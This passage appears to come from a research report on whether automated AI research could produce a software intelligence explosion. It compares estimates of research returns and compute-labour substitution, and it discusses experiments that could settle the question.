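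These results support Millidge at small scale but may not hold at the frontier. Patel and Han point out that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little spare capacity, whereas many improvements in model design exist to make very large runs possible. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study of runs between 10²⁰ and 10²² operations in which most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another, although the study's own new collection did considerably better. The choice of test also matters. One broad collection, the Pile, did worse than its predecessor on these benchmarks, perhaps because much of it is code, patents and scientific papers that the questions don't cover.

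Estimates of software progress can also miss compute used to produce training data. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, its teacher. DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute, a gain of more than thirtyfold if the teacher's own training is left out. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities but doesn't by itself produce a model better than the teacher. It cannot be the whole explanation for the measured progress, however, because the sixfold estimate excludes distilled models.

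For a loop driven by algorithms, it matters how people obtained the better data. AI researchers could probably automate filtering, since they can train on different selections and compare the results. But filtering draws on a finite stock of text, and Cunningham and colleagues expect it to give only a one-off boost. Millidge notes that companies also pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write examples. If progress depends on those people, more AI researchers will not speed it up in proportion. A third source is practice environments for reinforcement learning, which AI might learn to build for itself. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that data shortages would slow an accelerating loop without stopping it.

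### Errors in the compute figures

Calculating any residual also requires knowing how much compute a model used, which companies now rarely disclose. Outsiders have to infer it from clues such as a company's total supply of chips. For instance, according to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Ryan Greenblatt used Anthropic's chip supply to speculate that its model Mythos took around 10²⁷ operations.

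In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Mythos may be an exception, so this does not show that the guess about it was wrong.

A single model's efficiency is its effective compute divided by its training compute, so if an outsider's estimate of training compute is four times too high, the calculated efficiency is four times too low.

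Errors in estimates of training compute distort the estimated growth rate of efficiency only if the proportional error changes over time. Suppose a company's effective compute rose 100-fold in two years and outsiders believed its training compute had risen tenfold. They would calculate a tenfold gain in efficiency, or 3.2-fold a year. If they had overestimated the later model's compute fourfold but got the earlier one's right, training compute really rose 2.5-fold and efficiency 40-fold, or 6.3-fold a year. If they had overestimated both fourfold, the errors would cancel and 3.2-fold would be correct. If only the earlier estimate was too high, 3.2-fold would be an overestimate.

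Kaplan's disclosure concerns models from 2026, so it doesn't change the estimates based on earlier models unless outsiders made similar errors about those. But anyone who extends the series into 2026 with inflated figures for Claude, after accurate figures for earlier years, will make progress look slower than it was.

However, estimating k from the same faulty figures understates how much improvement comes from compute, which pushes the estimate of software progress back up. The sixfold estimate avoids this problem because its k comes only from the LLaMA models.

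Uncounted compute biases estimates of software progress upward. If companies use a growing amount of compute for reinforcement learning, or for generating synthetic data with other models, outsiders who count only pretraining underestimate the growth of training compute and attribute the difference to better software.

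## What returns to research do the AI series imply?

To turn a rate of AI software progress into an estimate of r, researchers also need to know how fast research effort grew. AI companies publish little about their research staff or experimental compute, so the earliest estimates for AI relied on counts of people who had published papers.

### Computer vision and reinforcement learning

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for two AI fields as they had for solvers, by updating a vague prior on a single average growth rate. In computer vision, where programs identify what an image shows, training efficiency doubled every nine months from 2012 to 2022. For reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, they used sample efficiency, which doubled every 11 months from 2015 to 2019. A doubling means that a program needs half as much practice to reach a given score.

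The median r is 1.44 for computer vision (90 per cent range 0.82 to 2.42) and 1.58 for reinforcement learning (0.46 to 3.67). Both medians favour acceleration, but both ranges include values that imply a slowdown.

The medians are close to the simple ratios, 1.45 for vision and 1.66 for reinforcement learning, so their accuracy depends on the growth rates behind them. Those ratios imply that the number of authors grew by about 89 per cent a year in vision and 58 per cent a year in reinforcement learning. Part of this difference in growth may come from the search terms. A paper counted as vision research only if it concerned both computer vision and deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, whereas a reinforcement learning paper needed only that label. Deep learning was a small field in 2012, so the vision count started from a low base and left out people who had long worked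 on vision by other methods. If the number of vision authors had grown by 58 per cent a year, the vision ratio would have been 2.0.

Other measures of efficiency give lower values. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, cites an OpenAI study of the compute needed to train a program to a fixed level of image recognition. Efficiency on that measure doubled every 16 months, which gives a ratio of 0.82 with the same growth in the number of authors. In reinforcement learning, the doubling time ranges from 10 to 18 months depending on the target score, and 18 months gives a ratio of 1.01.

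Epoch AI warns that r = 1 is not an exact threshold for either field, because neither series measures how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. For example, a program that learns from half as many practice games may need just as much compute to run.

### From cheaper training to more AI researchers

Eth and Davidson tried to bridge this gap. They count software as having doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips would. For language models, they assume that running efficiency improves about as fast as training efficiency, with both doubling roughly every six months. The evidence on running costs is that the price of using a model halved every 3.6 months, but cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins also contributed to that fall.

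They began with the vision estimate of 1.4, which they consider the most relevant to leading AI systems. Faster thinking and improvements made after pretraining multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Greater capability might raise it by another factor of two, so their best guess was about 1 to 4. They then lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while computing power was growing, whereas the closed loop holds it fixed.

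As a rough check, Forethought also compared how fast algorithms in general improve with how fast the computing profession grows. The median algorithm family in Sherry and Thompson's survey improved by 28 per cent a year on problems of size one billion, while the numbers of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year. This suggests an r of about 4. But the survey's median for problems of size one thousand was 6 per cent a year, which would put r at about 0.9.

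Forethought's August 2025 model, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, splits the adjustments into numbered steps. Each works as a multiplier, so it is possible to calculate where the chain would end if one step were left out:

| Step | Multiplier | r after this step | Final r without this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision estimate | | 1.4 | |
| More capable models | 2 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Improvements after pretraining | 1.45 | 4 | 0.8 |
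| No growth in experimental compute | 0.75 | 3 | 1.6 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 0.56 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Ideas harder to find by the time AI takes over | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The first multiplier converts gains in training efficiency into research capacity. When training efficiency doubles, a company can train a more capable model on the same chips. That model also costs about 30 per cent less to run than an equally capable one built by the old method. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the two gains together are worth about 1.7 doublings of the AI workforce, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Using 1.7 would make the final result of the chain 1.02, and using 2.5 would make it 1.5.

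The largest reduction, a multiplier of 0.56, adjusts for the scale of hardware. Each time computers grew, researchers could make easy improvements that worked only at the new size, which would stop if the stock of chips were fixed. The multiplier comes from two doubling times for image recognition, nine months divided by 16 months. However, the 16-month figure is for a fixed level of performance, and the hardware needed to reach that level shrank over the years. Davidson and Houlden note that progress on a constant amount of hardware might be slightly faster.

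The last step uses their steadily falling r and puts the ceiling about ten orders of magnitude away, with about three of those used up by 2030.

The upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9 and the downward ones by 0.3, so the final r is close to the initial vision estimate. If any one multiplier were 17 per cent smaller, the final r would be 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6, from a third of their median to three times it, and spread probability evenly over it on a log scale. This gives a 58 per cent probability that r is above 1, but that figure follows from the median and width they chose and is not a statistical finding.

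Davidson and Houlden also checked what happens if capability gains are left out. A fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the cost of running a model by a factor of between two and four, so r falls from 1.4 to about 1. Methods that make a finished model cheaper to run, such as storing its numbers less precisely, raise r to between 1 and 2. They consider this range consistent with their median of 1.2. But they left the three downward steps in the table out of this check, and applying them here too would reduce the range to between 0.3 and 0.6. Their case for acceleration therefore depends on the value of more capable researchers, which is much harder to measure than efficiency.

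Neither calculation has a separate step for limits to parallel work. The historical ratio already includes them, because the human researchers in the record also duplicated one another's work. In the August model, these limits affect how quickly progress speeds up or slows down. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 97 per cent as long as the one before under the model's central assumptions.

The limits would matter more if efficiency gains made AI researchers faster instead of more numerous, since one researcher working twice as fast does not duplicate a colleague's work. r would then be 2, with the model's other constants at their central values.

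### Greenblatt's calculation for language models

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt used the history of language models to argue that software progress could accelerate with a fixed supply of chips. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew three- to fourfold a year and computing power fourfold. Staff numbers had roughly tripled each year, but he reduced this to a doubling because average quality had fallen, and then to a 1.6-fold rise to allow for duplicated work.

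To divide the credit between people and chips, he guessed, partly from informal polls, that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times more slowly. This implies a weight of 0.4 for compute (the base-10 logarithm of 2.5) and 0.6 for labour. With efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year, the calculation is:

growth of effort = 0.4 × ln 4 + 0.6 × ln 1.6 = 0.84

r = ln 3.5 / 0.84 = 1.5

r with chips fixed = 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9

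The last line is needed because only the labour part of research effort keeps growing in a closed loop with fixed chips.

Greenblatt's original version favoured acceleration, but it compared growth factors over one year instead of growth rates, so the answer depended on using a year as the unit of time. A reader proposed the calculation above, and Greenblatt accepted the correction.

The weakest premise is the conversion from training efficiency to research labour. The figure of 0.9 is based on the assumption that one doubling of efficiency doubles the work AI researchers can do. Greenblatt's estimate was 1.1 doublings, which gives 0.99. Davidson replied that greater capability raises this to about two doublings, which gives 1.8. Nobody has measured this quantity, and Greenblatt called his own method of estimating it unprincipled. After the exchange, he raised his probability that such an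 acceleration is feasible from about 50 to about 60 per cent.

The guess about how compute affects research speed matters almost as much. Before any adjustment for capability, r with chips fixed would be 1.17 if researchers with a tenth of the compute worked half as fast, and 0.72 if they worked a third as fast.

### Two measures of effort for the same field

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill showed in 2025 how much the measure of effort matters. They first estimated r for language models using the number of deep-learning papers on language processing to measure effort. The central estimate was higher than for vision, and the whole 90 per cent range was above 1.

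They then measured effort by OpenAI's staff and spending on compute after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Staff grew 2.3-fold a year and compute spending 3.7-fold, while they took efficiency to be growing threefold. In OpenAI's 2024 budget, research compute cost $1 billion and salaries $700 million, a compute share of 59 per cent. A broader accounting that includes shares given to staff put it at about 75 per cent, so they used two-thirds:

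growth of effort = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15

r = 1.1 / 1.15 = 0.96

If the supply of chips is fixed, only the labour third of research input still grows, and r falls to 0.32. With a compute share of 59 per cent, r is 0.40, and with 75 per cent it is 0.23. The choice of compute share also explains most of the disagreement with Greenblatt, whose corrected result would fall from 0.9 to about 0.4 with a share of two-thirds.

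The estimates compare as follows, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets for the first two rows and the model's assumed range for the August 2025 row:

| Estimate | Progress measured by | Effort measured by | r while chips grow | r with chips fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, vision | Training efficiency, 2012–2022 | Authors | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) | |
| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Sample efficiency, 2015–2019 | Authors | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) | |
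| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Training efficiency | Papers | Above 1 (whole range) | Below 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Training efficiency | OpenAI's staff and compute, 2022–2025 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| Greenblatt, corrected | Training efficiency of language models | Staff and compute | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Forethought, March 2025 | Vision estimate, adjusted | Authors | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 |
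| Forethought, August 2025 | Vision estimate, adjusted | Authors | 4 | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |

Only the two Forethought rows include gains in capability. The seven rows share data and assumptions, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent studies would be.

### What the measures of effort leave out

An estimate of r is too high if true effort grew faster than the measure used for it, and too low if true effort grew more slowly.

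Counts of papers and authors miss most of the work that companies keep secret. Company research staff have grown quickly, so leaving them out probably makes the estimate of r too high. The counts also miss ideas from neighbouring fields. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which let information bypass layers of a network, and this technique draws heavily on computer vision research. If those fields grew more slowly than research on language, leaving them out makes the estimate too low.

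Company headcounts have the opposite problem, since they leave out university research that companies use. Ho and Whitfill think that both staff and computing power have grown more slowly in universities, so this omission makes the estimate of r too low. Suppose that outside research should get half the weight and grew by 0.5 a year in logarithmic terms. Total effort would then have grown by about 0.83 a year instead of 1.15, and their estimate of r would rise from 0.96 to 1.3. The correction would be smaller if ideas from universities often fail at the scale of the largest models.

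Measuring labour by headcount also assumes that new staff are as able as existing staff. If average ability falls as companies hire, effective labour grows more slowly than the headcount and the estimate of r is too low. Without Greenblatt's adjustment for quality, his corrected figure would be 0.74 instead of 0.9.

Leaving out experimental compute pushes r up. Dividing efficiency growth by OpenAI's staff growth alone gives 1.29, compared with 0.96 when compute is included.

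However, growth in compute may overstate the growth in useful experiments. Davidson and Houlden point out that the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, which have grown along with the supply of chips. If the number of useful experiments did not grow at all, the historical record would already describe research with a fixed supply of them, and 1.29 would be the relevant figure for a closed loop. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) found that whether compute and labour can replace each other depends on whether the model accounts for this growing scale.

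We cannot tell from the data which measure of research effort is best. Erdil and colleagues say that any serious measure should at least pass a test of whether it had any influence on progress. For Stockfish, test counts passed, but the test cannot be run for AI because a single average growth rate is too little data.

### Which rate of progress?

Even with a perfect measure of effort, r would depend on which published rate of software progress is correct. If effort triples each year, r is the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain divided by ln 3:

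| Efficiency gain per year | Origin of the figure | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Experiments with small training runs | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold | Cost of matching GPT-2 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold | Statistical fit to pretraining, 2024 | 1.00 |
| 6-fold | Capability index, 2025 | 1.63 |
| 10-fold | Ho's judgement for all training, 2026 | 2.10 |
| 16-fold | Median of a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher | 2.52 |

The threefold figure puts r exactly at the threshold only because it is rounded. The unrounded rate of 2.7 gives an r of 0.90, and its recalculated range gives an r between 0.37 and 3.8.

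The required rate is higher if chips are fixed. If labour has a weight of 0.6, as in Greenblatt's calculation, efficiency would need to have grown more than 6.2-fold a year for a closed loop to accelerate. If its weight is one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's, the required rate is 27-fold a year, above every figure in the table. These thresholds apply if doubling efficiency only doubles the amount of AI labour, and they would be lower if AI researchers also became more capable.

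In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho argues that several estimates of r are too low because they use the threefold rate, and that using the tenfold rate should raise them several-fold. But in the simple ratio, the change roughly doubles r. The higher rate also includes recent gains from post-training, so a fair comparison needs effort figures for the same years.

Ho also argues that the estimates are too high because they credit researchers with efficiency gains that came from scaling up training runs. If scale alone added the 63 per cent a year calculated in the previous section, research would account for only 1.8-fold of a threefold annual gain, and r would fall from 1 to 0.56. With a tenfold annual gain, research would account for about sixfold, and r would still be about 1.65. The two corrections led Ho to consider a software-only explosion less likely, but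 still possible.

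## Can more researchers make up for a shortage of computing power?

To allow for a fixed stock of chips, Greenblatt and Ho and Whitfill multiplied r by labour's weight in research. Their method treats that weight as a constant, which is hard to check against history because people and computing power both grew in past data, and computing power usually grew faster. In a closed loop with fixed chips, AI labour could grow a thousandfold while experimental compute stays the same. The loop may accelerate if the extra labour can substitute for the missing experiments, but otherwise it eventually slows down, however high r was in the historical record.

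### A ceiling on what labour can do

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. Applied to research effort, it is:

E = [a · K^ρ + (1−a) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

K is experimental compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI, each as a multiple of its starting level. The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of compute at the start, and ρ describes how easily one input replaces the other. At ρ = 1 the inputs are perfect substitutes and add up. At ρ = 0 the formula becomes K^a · L^(1−a), the constant-weight case that Greenblatt used, as did Ho and Whitfill. Below 0 the inputs are complements, and whichever is scarce becomes a bottleneck. Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), which is below 1 when the inputs are complements.

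Tom Davidson works through the case of ρ = −0.2 with equal weights in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). With compute fixed at 1, the formula becomes:

E = [0.5 + 0.5 · L^(−0.2)]^(−5)

As labour grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and E approaches 0.5^(−5), which is 32. Even an infinite number of researchers would therefore raise research effort only 32-fold. At ρ = 0 or above there is no such limit:

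| Labour multiplied by | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) | ρ = 0.61 (σ = 2.58) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 | 330 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 | 32,000 |
| Infinity | 5.7 | 32 | no limit | no limit |

Davidson treats the result as the pace of software progress itself. In Jones's equation, the pace is proportional to E^λ, where E is effort. If effort can grow at most 32-fold and λ = 0.6, progress can become at most eight times faster.

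A ceiling on effort is fatal to lasting acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find while effort stops growing. Whitfill and Wu derive the conditions for a closed loop with fixed compute. In the terms used here, they are:

- If ρ is above 0, the loop accelerates in the long run when r is above 1.
- If ρ is exactly 0, it does so when r multiplied by labour's weight is above 1.
- If ρ is below 0, it does so only if β is negative, meaning that each discovery makes the next one easier. Human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

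A loop with ρ below 0 can still accelerate for a while. It accelerates as long as the return to extra labour, which is r multiplied by labour's current weight, is above 1. If ρ = −0.2 and the weights start equal, labour's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.28 once labour has grown 100-fold, and to 0.09 after 100,000-fold growth. Because the weight starts at 0.5, acceleration can begin only if r is above 2. With r = 4, Forethought's figure before its allowance for fixed chips, acceleration would last until labour had grown 243-fold.

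This cannot be predicted from an r estimated while labour and compute grew together. Suppose that labour and compute both double every year, while efficiency triples. Doubling both inputs doubles research effort whatever ρ is, so r is 1.58. If compute then stops growing, the return to labour alone starts at 0.79 for both ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0.61. With ρ = −0.2, it falls to 0.45 after labour grows 100-fold and to 0.14 after labour grows 100,000-fold. With ρ = 0.61, it rises back towards 1.58. The return to labour could therefore fall in one field and rise in another, even if their historical data were identical.

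### Evidence from wages and chip prices

Whitfill and Wu made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They reasoned that a company trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher as compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and that the size of this response depends on how well one input replaces the other:

ln(K/L) = constant + σ · ln(wage / price of compute)

Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute. If companies respond by using 100 times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If they use only about three times as much, σ is 0.5.

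The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook, which does not separate researchers from other staff. Wages came from financial statements for most of DeepMind's years and three of OpenAI's, and from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports for the rest. The price of compute was based on rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Each company had its own constant in the equation, so permanent differences between companies did not affect the estimate.

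The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, labour and compute would be strong substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu tried a second version because larger frontier models may require larger experiments. They replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its biggest models, which is research compute divided by training compute. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. If σ is zero, more researchers would add nothing without more frontier-scale experiments.

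The same purchases can support both answers because the two versions price compute differently. Suppose a unit of computation becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow 1,000-fold and wages stay level. Raw compute has become cheaper relative to labour, but a frontier-scale experiment now costs 100 times as much as before. Suppose also that companies devote a growing share of their budgets to compute. If the input is raw compute, they are shifting their spending towards what became cheaper, as companies do when inputs are substitutes. But if the input is frontier experiments, they are spending more on something that became more expensive, presumably because labour could not replace it.

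The weakest data, those for research compute, bear directly on this choice. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the very close fit (an R² of 0.98) is weak evidence for that equation. The one-third ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 per cent. Getting the ratio wrong by the same factor every year would not bias σ, but a change in the true ratio over time would.

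Whitfill and Wu say their robustness checks give qualitatively similar results. This is true of the frontier version, where σ stays near or below zero in every check, but the raw-compute version is less stable. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives an estimate of 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, and calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. An elasticity of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and, with equal weights, implies a ceiling on research effort of about 325-fold.

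One statistical argument favours the frontier version. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. This is a reason to doubt the raw-compute version, though it doesn't validate the frontier version. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the evidence inconclusive.

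### Do useful experiments have to be large?

The definition of an experiment matters even more inside the loop than in the historical data. Suppose efficiency doubles while the stock of chips stays fixed. The same chips can then run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, because each needs half the computation. Since both inputs double, research effort doubles for every value of ρ, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1. Davidson thinks this undercuts the objection, which assumed that one essential input could not grow.

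Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips only if they can keep learning from models of a given ability. If a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run, the number of experiments stays the same, because better algorithms make the experiments and the largest run more capable in the same proportion. Epoch AI similarly suggests that software progress elsewhere may not do much to reduce the computation that experiments need.

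Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and there is no clear sign that it did. This counts against the estimate of σ near zero. But researchers may now learn more from each experiment, for example by using scaling laws to predict a large model's behavior from tests on small ones. Whitfill and Wu include this as a multiplier on the number of frontier experiments. A company that can extrapolate reliably from runs 1,000 times smaller has, in effect, 1,000 times as many experiments. If AI researchers become better at extrapolating than people are, the multiplier will rise and the bottleneck will ease. This can only go so far, because some algorithmic improvements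 help only at large scale and may not show up in small tests.

### The common pace of hardware and software

The main historical argument that software depends on computing power is that hardware and software have advanced at similar speeds in many fields. Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Estimating Idea Production*, collects examples in *Efficiency and resource use scaling parity*. In computer vision, better algorithms accounted for about 40 per cent of the improvement between 2012 and 2022, and more compute and data accounted for the rest. The best chess programs of 1997 were rated around 2,500 on 1997 hardware. Stockfish 8, a much later program, would have reached about 3,000 on the same hardware and reaches about 3,400 on hardware from 2015. Software therefore added about 500 points and hardware about 400. Grace's survey of six domains found a similar balance.

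If software advanced independently of hardware, there would be no obvious reason for their rates of progress to match. Erdil's co-author Tamay Besiroglu points out that the rates matched both before and after the rise of deep learning, and takes this as evidence that hardware and software are complements. This fits Epoch AI's suggestion that better hardware lets researchers try more complex algorithms. Robin Hanson argues in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* that if hardware drives gains in algorithms, those gains will slow when hardware progress slows, and self-improving algorithms are less likely to make enormous progress on their own.

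But Erdil shows that the rates could match without any such dependence. In his toy model, performance is the product of separate factors, such as the amount of hardware and the efficiency of software, and each follows its own version of Jones's equation. A manager divides a steadily growing budget so that the last dollar spent on each factor brings the same progress. In the long run, each factor grows at its own r multiplied by the growth rate of the budget. Hardware and software therefore grow at similar rates whenever their values of r are similar, even if neither depends on the other. If this explanation is right, the matching rates imply an r of roughly 1 for AI software, but they are not evidence about ρ. Erdil finds none of the available explanations completely satisfactory.

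The choice of examples weakens the argument further. In Sherry and Thompson's broad survey, nearly half of the algorithm families improved little or not at all, although cheaper hardware was available to everyone who worked on them. Faster computers were plainly not enough to produce better algorithms in those fields. The best test of whether they are necessary would be a growing research field whose computing power stood still for a decade, and none of these examples is such a field.

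### How strong are the replies to the bottleneck argument?

Before there were estimates for AI, researchers at Epoch AI used one from a study of US factories, which had found a σ of about 0.7 between labour and capital, or a ρ of about −0.4. With equal weights, this implies a ceiling of about six times the current pace. Davidson cites a wider range of economic estimates for ρ, from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings from about 2 to about 100 times the current pace.

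Forethought lists several reasons why such figures may mislead. The ratio of labour to capital in those studies typically varied only about twofold, whereas a closed loop could change it by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measured the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers gave a median guess that progress would become six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If they are right, ρ is very unlikely to be as low as −0.4, because that value limits the speed-up to sixfold, and raising everyone to an existing human standard would already reach that limit. A ceiling of 32 would be consistent with their guess. Davidson finds any ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, because abundant labour could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failures early and optimise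 every part of the software.

Substituting one input for another also tends to be easier over long periods, perhaps because firms gradually redesign their work around whichever input is plentiful. Factories take years or decades to do this. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers might do it in days or weeks, but this is conjecture because nobody has observed such systems.

A stronger objection came from a commenter on Davidson's argument, who estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012 and research labour by three or four. If the two are complements, compute's faster growth should have reduced its share of research spending. Starting from equal weights, with compute growing 10,000 times as much as labour, compute's share should have fallen below 3 per cent if ρ is −0.4, and to about 14 per cent if ρ is −0.2. Compute made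 up around two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. Davidson accepted this as evidence that ρ is above −0.2 in the simple version of the function. The evidence is much weaker if the relevant input is the number of frontier-scale experiments, which has changed far less.

Davidson settles on a ρ between −0.2 and 0 and argues that a bottleneck this strong would matter little until labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. The table above partly supports this. When labour grows tenfold, effort rises to 2.8 times its starting level with ρ = −0.2 and 3.2 times with ρ = 0. When labour grows a thousandfold, the figures are 10 and 32. But labour's weight falls sooner than these figures suggest, so acceleration can end long before effort nears its ceiling. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under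 a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

More recent models have not resolved the issue. Tadepalli finds acceleration in 49 per cent of simulations based on recent AI progress, but the model explicitly excludes experimental compute, so the result does not account for a compute shortage.

Autonomous research agents are starting to provide direct evidence of how labour and compute combine. *ComputeWise* (2026), a benchmark that gives agents research tasks on a simulated chip, found that eight leading models used only 52 per cent of their chip time for work needed to reach the answer. Better judgement could save compute, but removing all of that waste would less than double the compute available for useful work. Larger savings would have to come from finding the same answer with fewer or smaller experiments.

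*Athanor* (2026) reports the costs of a four-day campaign in which agents researched post-training methods. Chip time for experiments accounted for about $10,800 of the $11,800 total, and running the agents for 9 per cent. The agents spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. If cost shares reflect the value of each input, 1 per cent more agent labour would have added less than 0.1 per cent to research effort. When labour becomes cheap, its share of spending should fall if labour and computing power are complements and rise if they are substitutes. The agents' share was well below what companies spend on human staff, which hints that the two are complements. But the campaign's costs leave out the people who built the system, and the agents may not have been good enough to justify paying for more of them.

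### Experiments that could separate the possibilities

Ho and Whitfill concluded in 2025 that further analysis of existing records would add little, and called for experiments. One of their proposals is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise labour as well. The most informative design has four groups, with little or plenty of each input, because the sign of ρ depends on whether labour is worth more or less when compute is plentiful. With equal weights and tenfold differences, the predictions are:

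| Relation between the inputs | Gain in effort from 10 times the labour, with little compute | The same gain, with 10 times the compute | Prediction for a closed loop with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect complements (σ = 0) | None | 10-fold | Slows from the start |
| Moderate complements (ρ = −0.2) | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | Slows in the end; accelerates first only if r is above 2 |
| Constant weights (ρ = 0) | 3.2-fold | 3.2-fold | Accelerates if r is above 2 |
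| Substitutes (ρ = 0.61) | 4.6-fold | 2.2-fold | Accelerates in the long run if r is above 1 |

The last column assumes that better software does not make experiments cheaper. Ho and Whitfill propose a separate test of that assumption: find improvements in small training runs and check how many still work in large ones. If most do, researchers can rely on small experiments, and the frontier version of the bottleneck is much weaker. If few do, compute would be a severe constraint even for excellent researchers. However, a test at frontier scale costs as much as a frontier training run, which only a few companies can afford.

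Paying for large teams of people would also be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead. Experimenters could then also vary the amount of labour a hundredfold, enough for the predictions in the first table to differ widely. In a related study that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the AI evaluation organisation METR let agents spend increasing sums on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Their budget covered both thinking and experiments, so a shortage of compute is not the obvious explanation. An experiment with AI labour may therefore measure the limits of current agents as much as the value of compute.

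*TasteVal* (2026) reduces this problem by comparing AI systems with human experts under the same conditions. The researcher being tested only chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent carries them out. Each run has a budget of 40 hours on a single chip. Because everyone has the same compute, differences in the final score measure the gain from better judgement. Repeating the test with budgets of 4 and 400 hours would come close to the four-group design.

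The cheapest proposal from Cunningham and colleagues is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. Their answers would help estimate the weights on labour and compute, but would be poor evidence about ρ. With equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 38 per cent if ρ is −0.4, 40 per cent if it is −0.2, 41 per cent if it is 0 and 47 per cent if it is 0.61, and no manager can guess precisely enough to distinguish these cases. Managers' answers could only identify a case close to perfect complements, in which they would expect almost no gain from doubling either input alone. Asking about a hundredfold increase would separate the cases much better, but few managers have experience on which to base an answer.

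## Do results from human researchers carry over to AI researchers?

Because estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* points out, a modest difference between human and AI researchers could decide whether a closed loop speeds up. Applying figures from human research to such a loop takes several assumptions:

| Assumption | What the historical record covers | What a closed loop involves |
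|---|---|---|
| Extra workers duplicate one another's work to the same degree | Teams that grew a few-fold over several years, or 18-fold over four decades | AI labour that grows hundreds or thousands of times over |
| Ideas keep getting harder to find at the same rate | Levels of efficiency that people have already reached | Levels far beyond those |
| A gain in speed or ability is worth a known number of extra workers | Researchers who all think at about the same speed, within the human range of ability | Researchers who become much faster and abler |
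| The researchers can do every part of the work | People, who could | AI that may do some parts badly |

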